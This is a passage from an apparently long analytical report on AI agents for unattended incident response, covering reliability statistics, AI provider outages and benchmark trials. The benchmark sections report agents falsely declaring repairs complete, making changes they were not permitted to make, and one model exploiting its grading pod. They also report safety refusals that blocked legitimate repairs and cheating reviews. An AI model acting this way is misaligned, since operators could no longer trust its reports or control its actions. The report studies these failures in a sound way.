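Despite these gaps, an agent may still be worth having where the alternative is no night cover. In the example it cuts downtime by 63%, and it would have to cause about ten extra ten-hour outages a year to lose that advantage. If the agent wrongly reports success and closes the alert, the day shift may take longer to find the fault, but these silent failures would have to last 22 hours on average before the agent did worse than no cover. A small company that cannot staff a rota could reasonably accept these risks, as long as the agent cannot do damage that outlasts the outage, such as deleting data.

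Yearly downtime is a sensible measure for a shop's website and for some parts of a hospital or railway, such as its booking system, but not for ambulance dispatch, where one silent failure could lead to deaths even if the yearly average is good. For safety functions, the rate of dangerous failures matters more. At 20 incidents a year, even SIL 1 would allow fewer than one dangerous failure in 228 incidents.

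### When one event disables both the service and the agent

An agent is itself a service that depends on a model provider, a network and a login system. Suppose it is unavailable 0.5% of the time, independently of the incidents it has to handle. In the example, this adds only about 30 minutes a year to the system's downtime when the agent covers it alone.

Common-cause failures are much more damaging. A common-cause failure is one event that disables both a system and the agent meant to restore it. In the DynamoDB outage, the engineers had to repair some of their own internal tools before they could continue, and an agent that depended on the same region might have stopped working altogether. If a share c of incidents also disables the agent, and nobody else is watching, yearly downtime becomes

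D = N[(1 − c)·X + c·n]

where X is the average downtime of the other incidents. With a c of 0.1, or two such incidents a year, even an agent that resolved everything else in ten minutes would reach only 99.78%. To stay above 99.9%, that otherwise perfect agent could afford one such incident every 17 months.

Multiplying the downtime rates of a service and its agent underestimates how long both are down together if the same events can stop both. If the service is down 0.1% of the time, the agent is down 0.5% of the time, and they fail independently, both are down for 2.6 minutes a year. If a tenth of the service's downtime comes from events that also stop the agent, both are down for at least 53 minutes a year.

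Treynor and colleagues give a similar warning about storing data in three places. If each copy is available 99.9% of the time, all three would in theory be unavailable at once for about 0.03 seconds a year. They note that the correlation between failures is never zero in practice, so the real downtime is much longer. Distance does not guarantee independence, and two different systems close together may be safer than two copies of the same system far apart.

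Even long tests can fail to reveal that failures assumed to be independent are related. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA consider separately written versions of a program that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often, a 100-year test would still most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that the versions were independent. Butler and Finelli also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict.

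An agent's repeated attempts also tend to fail on the same tasks. Fu and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, 15 times on each task. It passed every run on three tasks and failed every run on four. Its overall failure rate was 41%, so if failures were independent, two attempts at a randomly chosen task would both fail 17% of the time. Based on its results for each task, the figure is about 30%. If Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 made the second attempt, both would fail about 22% of the time, so a different company's model looks like a better backup than a second try. But a backup helps only if the first failure is detected.

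### How many trials a claim needs

If an agent fails a share f of incidents, the probability of seeing at least one failure in m independent trials is

1 − (1 − f)^m

Supporting a claim of 99% success at 95% confidence takes 299 trials, enough that an agent with a 1% failure rate would have a 95% chance of failing at least once. The table assumes that the agent passes every trial.

| Success rate claimed | Trials with no failures | Time at 20 incidents a year |
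|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 1.5 years |
| 97% | 99 | 5 years |
| 99% | 299 | 15 years |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 150 years |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to demonstrate a 99% success rate from 299 to 473, which would take 24 years. An agent also has to be much better than the claimed rate to have a good chance of demonstrating it. An agent with a true success rate of 99.5% would complete 299 trials without a failure only 22% of the time.

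These figures hold only if the trials are representative of the incidents the agent will face, which repeated runs of the same few incidents are not. Fu and colleagues give a 95% interval of 43% to 74% for GPT-6 Astra's 300 runs, which is wide because the runs covered only 20 tasks. With 300 different incidents, the interval would have been roughly 53% to 65%.

### Why testing has limits

Butler and Finelli were concerned with far stricter requirements, such as one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single failure would take over 1.1 million years to appear with one copy of the system running, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also examined a shortcut in which engineers fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. For one program, the last bug that needed to be found would alone take about 340,000 years to appear. They saw two unappealing alternatives,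 accepting a weaker requirement or giving up on proving reliability by experiment.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reach a similar conclusion by a Bayesian route, which starts from what an assessor believes before the test. An assessor who knows nothing in advance and then sees a system run without failure for a time t₀ should put the probability of a further time t without failure at

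t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After one year without failure, there is a 50% chance of another and a 9% chance of ten more. An assessor can claim much better odds only by starting with strong beliefs, which need their own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider what a good development process, redundancy and mathematical proof can add, and find that all of it together would often fall several orders of magnitude short of the strictest reliability requirements.

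Neither argument rules out proving that an agent succeeds 99% or 99.9% of the time. Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test quickly. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, even their one-in-a-billion requirement would take only 16 days to test. They set such systems aside because real-time controllers rarely fit this description, but incident-response agents do, since an agent may act 20 times a year and a trial might take an hour. A company that ran 100 trials at once could finish 2,995 in about 30 hours.

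It is harder to tell whether the simulated trials are good enough. Looking back after two decades, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. Confidence then depends more on the test environment and on the "oracle", the part of the test that decides whether an answer is right. Fu and colleagues checked their oracle with a fault that recurred about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault resolved after a test write happened to succeed between two recurrences. An oracle that relied on the agent's report would have recorded 11 successes, but their checks rejected all 11. Fu and colleagues present this as evidence about their checks, not about the agents.

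Engineers can produce incidents on demand by breaking a system on purpose, which is called fault injection, but they can produce only the kinds they think of. Fault injection would probably have missed the DynamoDB failure, which depended on two programs acting in an unlucky order. Cloud companies can at least copy a service and break the copy. Grid operators and hospitals would have to rely more on simulators, and could not test anything the simulators omit.

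Pooling real incidents avoids this problem. A hundred companies with 20 incidents a year each would collect 2,995 in about 18 months. The pooled success rate might not hold for any one company, though, especially one with unusual systems. The records also need enough detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines records that show that a self-driving car's software failed but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. Assessors can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions from such records even when they try to use them cautiously. Incident records that don't separate escalated failures from silent ones would have a similar weakness, since in the example an escalated failure lasts an hour and a silent one lasts all night.

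Another reply is to deploy in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe this approach for self-driving cars, where the operator limits the risk at first and extends the deployment as evidence of safe operation builds up. This limits the harm while the operator collects incidents, but a strong claim still needs the same number of them.

### How model updates weaken earlier evidence

All this evidence applies to the agent as it was during the test. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explicitly states that tests support a reliability claim only if engineers run them on the same version of the software. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a repair can weaken a claim, because it may introduce a new fault, which engineers can rule out only by running the software for a long time again. Replacing the language model inside an agent is a much larger change than fixing one bug.

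A model that does better overall can still do worse on a particular kind of incident. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% of Fu and colleagues' trials, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, passed 36%. But on one task, in which a change of settings stops a chat service from sending messages, the newer model passed 3 of 15 runs and the older one passed 9. Chance may explain part of that gap, but an operator whose service often failed in this way could lose availability by upgrading. Some statistical methods for applying earlier evidence after a change assume that the change is an improvement, as Salako and Muhammad note. An overall gain on a benchmark does not justify that assumption for each kind of incident.

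Unlike simulated tests, real incidents can't be rerun on each new version of the agent. If an operator keeps one version for a year and it resolves all 20 incidents, the operator can be 95% confident only that its success rate is at least 86%. In the example, an agent with an 86% success rate and nobody to call would give 99.71% availability, slightly less than the engineer alone.

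## Outages, withdrawals and refusals in the AI services that agents depend on

An agent's software may run alongside the service it looks after, but its decisions usually come from a model on another company's servers. The agent sends requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), and it cannot make decisions if the API fails. When Claude goes down, Palcuie, a member of Anthropic's staff, has to repair it without Claude's help.

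### Published uptime

Remote OpenClaw's blog post *Is Claude down?* (2026) quotes 98.94% uptime from Anthropic's status page in mid-April. On the same page, Anthropic (2026) reported 99.17% for its API over the 90 days to 10 June and 99.46% by 26 August, so the service seems to be improving. OpenAI (2026) reported 99.99% for its APIs from December 2025 to March 2026, and 99.91% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure had dropped to 99.64% by early September, according to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime*.

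| Service or target | Uptime | Downtime per 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic API, to 16 April 2026 | 98.94% | 22.9 hours |
| Anthropic API, to 10 June 2026 | 99.17% | 17.9 hours |
| Anthropic API, to 26 August 2026 | 99.46% | 11.7 hours |
| OpenAI APIs, December 2025 to March 2026 | 99.99% | 13 minutes |
| A service with a 99.9% target | 99.9% | 2.2 hours |
| A service with a 99.99% target | 99.99% | 13 minutes |

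The two companies' figures are hard to compare because status pages count partial outages differently. Anthropic's *Uptime History* (2026) runs on Atlassian's Statuspage. Atlassian's *Display historical uptime of components* explains that a partial outage counts 30% as much as a major one, so Anthropic's 11.7 hours could represent as much as 39 hours of partial outages. OpenAI's page appears to use software from incident.io, which counts partial outages in full, as its *Uptime calculation* describes.

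Under both rules, "degraded performance" counts as uptime, so the label the provider chooses can determine whether an incident counts as downtime. IsDown's *Outage in OpenAI* (2025) records a September 2025 incident that was classed as minor but involved about ten hours of elevated errors. OpenAI also averages its figures over all models and customers, and warns that an individual customer's availability may differ.

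Even so, Anthropic's 99.46% uptime would not by itself rule out unattended coverage. If outages and incidents were unrelated, a service with 20 incidents a year would have one during an API outage about once in nine years. If the API was at least partly out 1.8% of the time, as 39 hours would imply, this would happen about once in three years. Outages are more dangerous when they share a cause with the incident or also disable the agent's backup.

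User reports suggest that outages are becoming more common. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) describes an analysis by Ookla, which collects such reports. Ookla counted the days on which an AI service received more than ten times its median number of reports. The total for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 a year later, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Part of this increase probably reflects Claude's growth, because Claude drew almost no reports in early 2025, which lowered the median Ookla used for the whole period.

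### Outages in August and September 2026

From 04:50 to 07:36 UTC on 24 August, requests to several Claude models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5, failed unusually often. Switching between these two models would have helped an agent little. Anthropic posted its first notice at 05:06, 16 minutes after the errors began. Treynor and colleagues' example allows 17 minutes for a whole incident, so an agent's software has to detect failed requests itself. The status page is also not always available, and on 14 August an invalid certificate made it unreachable for some users for about three hours.

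Agents are more exposed than people to errors that affect only some requests. The agents in Fu and colleagues' trials took an average of 68 steps. If each step needs one request and a tenth of requests fail at random, an agent that never retries has less than one chance in a thousand of completing all 68. With up to three retries per step, its chance rises to about 99%. Retries therefore work well against scattered errors and add few requests, but they help little when every request fails for an hour.

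An agent can also lose access to a model that is still working. On 24 August, users twice had trouble signing in to Claude, once for six minutes and once for eight. This included users who connected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through a subscription.

On 3 September, three AI providers had overlapping service problems. Anthropic reported errors on several models from 6:23 a.m. Pacific time and a fix at 9:16, according to ITPro's *‘AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add-on’*. SpaceXAI's model Grok failed at about 6:30 and was down for three and a half hours. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that a routing error kept some users out of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, from about 7:43 to 8:17, and that more errors followed.

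SpaceXAI traced Grok's failure to its computing centre in Memphis. Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026) reports that the company also apologised to partners it did not name. Anthropic rents computers from SpaceXAI, so a failure at one site may have disabled both Grok and its competitor Claude. Anthropic blamed only "an infrastructure issue", and Xinhua notes that nothing public confirms a common cause. OpenAI's routing error is enough to explain ChatGPT's outage, though some people suggested that users switching from Claude and Grok had overloaded it.

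An operator who used Claude with Grok as a backup would have had neither for most of the morning. A backup from OpenAI might have worked, because the reports mention problems with ChatGPT and Codex but not with the API that an agent would normally call. Google's Gemini stayed up, according to Notebookcheck. Charlie Dai, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, tells ITPro that companies should use several models, but that they cannot assess the shared risks unless providers explain their outages. Both points seem right, and his advice is much harder to follow when companies cannot assess those risks.

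### When a cloud provider fails

A cloud failure can cut an agent off from much more than its model. On 12 June 2025, a Google Cloud program that authorizes requests crashed when it read a new policy containing blank fields. The policy had spread to every region within seconds, so the program crashed around the world. According to Google's incident report, engineers found the cause within ten minutes and deployed the main fix within forty. One large region took up to two hours and forty minutes to recover because restarting copies of the program overloaded the database they depended on.

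The failure affected both Google Cloud's system for managing identities and permissions and Vertex AI, through which customers use Gemini and other models. It also took down Google's status page, so the first public notice came about an hour late. Some customers ran their monitoring on Google Cloud and received no signal that anything was wrong. An agent built entirely on Google Cloud could have lost its model, telemetry and credentials at the same time, and might never have received the alert that was supposed to start it.

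The DynamoDB outage could instead have cut an agent off from the tools it needed. Errors in the AWS sign-in page could have kept it from getting credentials, errors in Lambda could have stopped its repair scripts, and errors in the call-centre product could have stopped telephone alerts built on it. An agent whose model was still running elsewhere might then have understood the problem but been unable to act or call for help. Ookla analyst Luke Kehoe, in Broadband Breakfast's *Ookla* (2026), says that businesses inherit the AI provider's risk as well as the cloud provider's.

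The tools that agents use can fail too. Pingoru (2026), a site that copies providers' notices, records a three-hour disruption on 20 July 2026 to ChatGPT and Codex tasks that used GitHub, caused by a partial GitHub outage. During such an outage, an agent could still reason but might be unable to inspect recent code changes or roll one back. For October 2026, APIStatus.watch's *API Reliability Report October 2026* (2026) counts 11 major or critical incidents at Anthropic and 6 at OpenAI, along with 10 at GitHub and 7 at Grafana Cloud, a monitoring service. Providers apply these labels themselves, so the counts are only a rough guide, but they suggest that an agent's tools need backups as much as its model does.

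### Worse answers without an outage

In August and early September 2025, three faults made some of Claude's answers worse while the service kept running. According to Anthropic's postmortem that September, one fault sent requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It began on 5 August and affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A routine change to traffic distribution on 29 August made it worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. Users who had reached a wrong server were likely to reach it again. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.

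Anthropic's tests missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. An unattended agent would have been worse off than those users. Its API, telemetry and credentials would all have worked normally, but the sticky routing might have given it poor answers throughout an incident. Neither rule for calculating uptime would have counted those answers as downtime.

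An operator could look for such faults by regularly giving the agent a practice incident with a known answer. If each run makes a single request and 16% of requests are affected, 18 independent runs have a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. At 0.8%, reaching the same chance takes about 373 runs, and an affected request might still return a correct answer. Practice incidents would probably reveal a severe decline within a day, but a slight one could go unnoticed for weeks.

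An agent can also stall. In Hindustan Times' *Is Claude down*, a user says Claude was still reviewing a software design seven hours after being asked to on 17 August 2026, and that Codex then did the job in minutes. Anthropic's notices for that day cover only about an hour and a half of errors. This is a single anecdote, and the task itself may have caused the delay. An operator would need a timer outside the agent to catch such a stall.

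Fu and colleagues saw a related problem with Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 model. More than a third of its failed runs ended without the agent declaring the repair finished, and they say its provider had not given it enough capacity.

### Suspensions, pauses and retirements

A provider can also withdraw a working model. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 lasted about 18 days, 37 times the downtime implied by Anthropic's API uptime figure for the 90 days to late August. An agent that depended on that model alone would have been available for at most 95% of the year. At 20 incidents a year, about one would have occurred during the suspension. Anthropic publishes uptime by product, not by model, so suspending one model does not necessarily lower the API figure.

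In September 2026, OpenAI paused some tool use by its most capable models. The pause seems to have applied to the company's own training and testing, and there is no clear sign that customers lost access. A similar pause that affected customers could leave an agent able to answer questions but unable to read a log or restart a server. Because such withdrawals follow decisions about safety or law, a provider might make them suddenly and could not promise when they would end.

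Anthropic's policy has been to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. An operation with 20 incidents a year would have only about three in 60 days, too few to test a replacement model properly. An operator without a good simulator may therefore have to choose between an untested model and no agent.

### Refusals during repair work

Repairing a system can look like attacking it, since both may involve testing connections, changing permissions and reading configuration files. Model providers add safeguards against cyber misuse, and in Fu and colleagues' trials these sometimes blocked legitimate repairs. Most refusals cleared on a retry, and Fu and colleagues counted any that persisted after three retries as failures. They do not report how many there were.

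Refusals are easier to handle than wrong answers because the agent's software can usually detect them and then retry, switch to another model or page someone. If there is nobody to page, the remaining danger is a refusal halfway through a repair. For example, an agent might move traffic away from a damaged group of servers and then be unable to start their replacements.

Refusals can also stop a second model from checking the first one's work. Fu and colleagues asked four models to look for cheating in their 3,000 trial records. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 696 of the records, Claude Opus 5 refused 138, GPT-6 Astra refused 11 and Gemini 3.8 Flash refused none. These requests dealt explicitly with exploits, so ordinary reviews would probably meet fewer refusals. But Opus 5.5 passed more of the repair trials than Opus 5 and refused about five times as many records. An upgrade could therefore improve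 the repairs but leave more of them unchecked.

AI services might refuse operators of water, power and hospital systems more often than they refuse web companies, because commands to industrial or medical equipment could look especially dangerous out of context. No one seems to have measured this, so these operators would have to test an agent on their own procedures before relying on it.

### Backups and their costs

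A backup model from the same provider helps when the fault is limited to one model, but many faults affect more than one. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorts 156 serious incidents in language model services into four groups: infrastructure, model configuration, the software that runs the model, and operations. A failure in any of these could affect both the main model and a backup from the same provider.

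A second provider removes some of these links, and switching to its model can mean only a small loss of capability. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% of Fu and colleagues' trials and GPT-6 Astra passed 59%. But their results on individual tasks sometimes differed widely. On a task in which users could not save new records and background jobs failed, Astra passed all 15 runs and Opus 5.5 passed none. On another, in which first messages and then storage slowed down, Opus 5.5 passed 13 runs and Astra passed none. An operator who has tested only the main model therefore knows very little about what the backup can repair.

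Testing both models thoroughly means running every trial twice and repeating the tests whenever either provider changes its model. At the average of $2.00 per trial for Opus 5.5, the 299 trials needed to support a claim of 99% success would cost about $600 in model fees. Building enough realistic incidents is likely to cost far more.

Running a model locally protects against provider outages, suspensions and forced retirements because the operator keeps a copy, but the loss of capability is larger. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that anyone can download, passed 31% of the trials. In the earlier example, each repair takes 10 minutes and each unnoticed failure lasts 480 minutes. Suppose two of the 20 yearly incidents also cut off the main model, and nobody is on call.

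| Backup for those two incidents | Expected downtime from them |
|---|---|
| None | 960 minutes |
| GLM-5.3, run locally | about 670 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5.5, from a second provider | about 450 minutes |

These figures assume that the backup survives the event and that the switch to it works. Using the local model, GLM-5.3, as the main model instead of Astra for all 20 incidents would add about 2,700 minutes of downtime a year, far more than the 290 minutes it saves as a backup.

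For some critical systems, an agent's ability to keep working during an outage may matter more than its average performance. A grid operator restoring power after a blackout may have no internet connection, and the model provider may have lost power too. An agent for that job would need to run on site with its own power supply. So would an agent for a hospital or an emergency call centre whose network connection can fail along with its other systems. Somebody would then have to maintain the local computers as another critical system.

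Scripts need no model, and engineers could test them more completely than GLM-5.3. If they fixed a third of the incidents in which the main model was unavailable, they would do about as well as GLM-5.3 in the example. They could also undo a half-finished repair when the model becomes unavailable or refuses to continue, provided the agent records each change before making it. But a script needs credentials and a working path to the service. If it runs in the failed cloud region or signs in through the system that is down, it will stop along with the agent.

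## Experiments in which an agent handles one incident at a time

An agent whose model and tools are working still has to find the fault and repair it. Researchers test this ability with fault injection. They deploy an application, send it simulated user traffic and plant a fault, such as a wrong port number or a database that accepts too few connections. They then give the agent tools and a time limit, and score its diagnosis, its repair or both. Because they planted the fault, they know the right answer and can repeat the incident many times. On Zhao and colleagues' scale, such tests provide E1 evidence, one grade above an untested concept.

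In some of these tests, the agent reads recorded logs and metrics from a failure and names the cause. Every agent sees the same evidence, which makes comparison easy, but none can change the system, so researchers can score only the diagnosis or a proposed repair. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026), in *SREGym*, argue that recordings reduce troubleshooting to sorting through logs. An engineer facing a live system, by contrast, forms a theory, tries something and watches how the system responds.

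Reliably recognising a repair in a live test is difficult. Clark and colleagues point out that in ITBench, an earlier benchmark, an agent could pass 8 of 18 repair problems by repeatedly restarting programs, which cleared the alert but left the defect in place. They also object to tools that produce symptoms, such as dropped network packets, without an underlying defect, because the only true repair is then to switch off the tool.

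### The Incident-Arena trials

Fu and colleagues built their 20 tasks on three applications: a chat service modelled on Slack (13 tasks), the business software Frappe (six) and the online shop Saleor (one). All three run on Kubernetes, which manages an application's programs in small units called pods and replaces those that stop. The faults were wrong settings, defects in the code, or problems that developed while the application was running. Twelve tasks combined two or three faults.

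The agent worked from its own pod and had 60 minutes. It could read metrics and logs but had only narrow permissions to make changes, and it could not visit sites such as GitHub to look up the applications' code. Fu and colleagues tested ten models, nearly all in agent software made by the model's own developer. They ran each task three times at every available level of reasoning effort, for a total of 3,000 runs.

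Fu and colleagues passed a run only if it met both an outcome gate and a safety gate. For the outcome gate, they kept traffic flowing for three minutes after the agent finished and measured how many requests succeeded and how fast. For the safety gate, they restarted the affected service or triggered the fault again to see whether the repair held. They also checked that the agent had changed only what the task allowed and had left protected data intact. An agent therefore could not pass by emptying a queue or turning off the traffic.

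The best result came from GPT-6 Astra at its second-highest effort setting. The top score is 64.3% in the paper's abstract, 65% in its conclusion and 60% in one of its charts. Each configuration had only 60 runs, so the highest and lowest of these figures differ by about three runs. The table averages over all effort settings, and its last column gives each model's most common kind of failure, with its share of that model's failures.

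| Model | Runs passed | Average model cost per run | Most frequent failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59% | $3.28 | Never declared the repair finished (32%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | $2.00 | Declared it finished too early (32%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44% | $3.99 | Declared it finished too early (34%) |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39% | $0.81 | Never declared it finished (27%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37% | $2.51 | Repair did not last (30%) |
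| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | $2.30 | Changed something off limits (29%) |
| GLM-5.3 | 31% | $1.97 | Repair did not last (32%) |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28% | $1.14 | Changed something off limits (30%) |
| Grok 4.7 | 26% | $6.27 | Repair did not last (33%) |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 26% | $1.49 | Never declared it finished (36%) |

Across all models, 71% of runs passed the outcome gate, but nearly half of those failed the safety gate, so 38% of runs passed both. If Fu and colleagues had checked only whether the service recovered, they would have reported almost twice the success rate.

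Which figure matters more depends on whether a day shift takes over in the morning. If one does, a repair that would not survive a restart may be good enough for one night, because the day shift can finish the job. But three minutes of healthy traffic is little evidence that a repair will last until 9 a.m. And if an agent changed settings it had no permission to change, the day shift may have a second problem to fix.

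Fu and colleagues aimed their tasks at known weaknesses of leading models, which probably lowered the scores, so these rates don't estimate how many ordinary incidents an agent would resolve. Of the eight authors, three work at the company Abundant AI, one at the company Adrenaline AI, and the rest at two universities and a hospital. None lists a developer of the tested models as an employer, so the ranking is less of a concern than the selection of tasks. Thirteen of the 20 tasks use one chat service, so an agent that happened to understand that service well would look better than it is.

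### Why the repairs failed

Fu and colleagues assigned each failure to the first class that fitted it in an ordered list. The shares below combine their figures for the ten models. They are approximate because the class counts add up to 1,948 failures, while the gate results imply 1,861.

| Kind of failure | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Repair did not last | 27% | The old setting returned after a restart |
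| Declared finished too early | 24% | A queue of delayed work was still draining |
| Changed something off limits | 22% | The agent altered a part of the system unrelated to the fault |
| Never declared finished | 16% | The hour ran out |
| Fault or its damage remained | 9% | The database still held duplicate records |
| Other | 3% | |

Incomplete repairs are especially worrying for unattended work. On the tasks with several faults, the agent carried out only part of the reference repair in 595 runs. It declared 549 of these complete, and nearly all of them failed.

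Agents started quickly, taking a median of 3.3 minutes to reach the first correct action. They eventually carried out every step of the reference repair in 55% of runs, but only 59% of those runs passed. Some agents stopped before the service had recovered, and others undid their own work. In 145 runs, the agent moved a maintenance job to another unsafe time, and in 38 it set a connection limit correctly but later raised it too far.

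Fu and colleagues conclude that agents are held back mainly by failing to detect when to stop, but their data only partly support this. In about 65% of the failures with a usable record, the agent never completed the reference repair, so stopping at the right moment would rarely have helped.

They also found that agents did better when they declared success soon after the last correct step. Among runs with the full repair in place, 72% passed if the agent finished within two minutes of that step and 19% if it took ten minutes or more. The same pattern appeared within 11 of the 12 tasks that had enough runs to compare. The failures may have caused the delays, since an agent has a reason to continue only if it still sees errors, so cutting it off early might not help. It would be safer to block further changes once the service looks healthy and let an independent monitor decide whether the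 incident is over.

More reasoning improved the results only slightly. Across the eight models with five reasoning effort settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost per run rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The 95% interval for the change in pass rate runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 13.8, so there may be no real effect. Changing the model made a much larger difference. GPT-6 Astra passed 59% of its runs, compared with 37% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so new models could soon make any figure in this section out of date.

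It is unclear how often agents tried to cheat, because the four models that checked the records disagreed widely. Of the 2,272 runs that all four scored, Claude Opus 5 flagged 15% and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68%. A clearer case came from an earlier version of the tasks, in which Fu and colleagues had left out the instructions for submitting a repair. Without being asked to, Claude Opus 5 attacked the grading pod and got it to run code Claude had written. An agent on a real network that could not finish its job might also try to exploit a neighbouring system.

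### SREGym

Clark and colleagues built 90 problems with faults in the applications, Kubernetes, the operating system and the hardware. They tested Stratus, an agent designed for operations work, and the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, using models from early 2026. Each agent attempted each problem three times, with 30 minutes per run.

The agent first submitted a written diagnosis. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded it by answering nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether the agent had distinguished the faulty component from others the fault had affected. The grader agreed with a human expert on 95 of 100 sampled diagnoses, which is reassuring because two of the tested agents ran on the same model as the grader. For the repair, Clark and colleagues used software to check that the fault was gone and the system was healthy.

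Claude Code had the best diagnosis rate, 72.6%, and Stratus had the best repair rate, 78.5%. Claude Code also had the highest rate of correct diagnosis and successful repair in the same run, 60.7%.

Those scores come from systems with nothing else going on. Clark and colleagues repeated the tests with harmless background disturbances that are common in production, such as an unrelated pod restarting. Every agent's diagnoses got worse. The repair rate of Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 61.1%, while Claude Code's stayed at about 76%. Agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, and in several cases they found evidence of the real fault but ignored it because it did not fit their explanation.

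The agents did much worse on 13 problems of kinds that earlier benchmarks left out. Claude Code's combined rate was 60.8% on problems taken from those benchmarks and 28.2% on the new kinds. In one of these, a disk occasionally returned read errors. Stratus and Claude Code blamed the application's error handling in every run and never looked at the disk's records. Another was a retry storm, in which a brief overload made requests time out and the automatic retries kept the system overloaded after the original cause was gone. No agent identified both of the conditions that together caused this kind of failure.

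Speed looks like a smaller problem. Codex took about six minutes on average to finish its repair attempt and Claude Code about twelve, counting each timeout as thirty minutes. An agent that starts immediately would have fifteen minutes in the worked example for a 99.99% target. However, the averages seem to include quick attempts that failed, which would make the agents look somewhat better than they are.

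SREGym's 78.5% and Incident-Arena's 64.3% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that agents got worse during 2026 or that SREGym's agents are better. Incident-Arena required repairs to survive a restart and stay within a permitted list of changes, which SREGym did not. SREGym's agents could also run general Kubernetes commands, while Incident-Arena's had narrow permissions. The applications, faults and time limits differed too, and no model appeared in both tests. Incident-Arena's average was 71% on recovery alone, so the scoring could account for about half of the difference.

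### From a correct diagnosis to a safe repair

A correct diagnosis often fails to produce a correct repair. In *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026) studied the step from diagnosis to repair using R2Act, their benchmark of 302 recorded incidents from a demonstration shop. For each incident, a model read the evidence, named the faulty service and the type of fault, and proposed one action and its target. The researchers compared that plan with a list of valid plans for the incident.

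Five models with access to retrieved reference material identified the right service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents, but their plans were valid in only 36.8% to 60.3%. Even when a model identified both the service and the type of fault correctly, its plan was invalid in 39.5% to 62.0% of cases. Typically the model chose the wrong kind of action, such as restarting a service when the fault was in a routing rule.

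Much of this gap comes from DNS faults. All five models failed on all 96 DNS incidents, often because the plan left out a required target, and these failures make up 480 of their 755 invalid plans. On the other incidents, about 73% of the plans were valid. An agent on a live system might get an error message when it sends an incomplete command and then correct the command, so the problem is probably smaller for agents that can try again than it is in R2Act.

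The best model was also barely better at choosing actions than a fixed rule that assigns one action to each type of fault. When Qi and colleagues gave the rule the correct diagnosis, 59.9% of its plans were valid, compared with 60.3% for the best model. For familiar faults, an operator might therefore do just as well using an agent only for diagnosis and a script to take the action.

As a further check, Qi and colleagues injected the faults again on a live system and carried out the plans of one model, Qwen. All 146 of its valid plans restored service. They counted a recovery only if the plan was already on the list of valid plans, so the result cannot be used to estimate how many supposedly invalid plans would also have worked.

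Clark and colleagues' agents could retry repairs, and their success depended less on a correct diagnosis. They repaired the fault 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% of the time after a wrong one. Repairs after a wrong diagnosis succeeded either because a standard remedy happened to work or because the failure persisted and the agent revised its diagnosis. On quiet systems, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one.

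This kind of trial and error is reasonable when the agent can undo each attempt, so it suits web services, including a hospital's booking system or a railway's timetable website. When an agent switches high-voltage lines or changes the settings of an infusion pump, a second attempt may come too late. The success rate after a single attempt is then the relevant one, and R2Act may be the better guide despite its artificial format.

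Databases fall in between, because an agent can easily restart one but may not be able to recover deleted records. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight automated systems on 106 problems in live copies of PostgreSQL, a widely used database. On average, the systems diagnosed 32.7% of the problems correctly, achieved the required outcome in 19.6% and did so safely in 12.4%. More than a third of the repairs that worked therefore appear to have broken a safety condition.

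The best automated system made safe repairs in 17.9% of the problems (about 19), and human database administrators did so in 93.4% (about 99). The human score is valuable because a pass rate is hard to interpret without knowing how a competent engineer would do on the same tasks. The size of the gap depends on how much time and practice the administrators had, and on which models were tested. Two of the automated systems used GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has since released stronger models, but closing a 75-point gap would take a very large improvement.

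Agents also overstep boundaries when their instructions are incomplete. Fu and colleagues report that this happened in 55.8% to 67.8% of such runs in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

### False alarms

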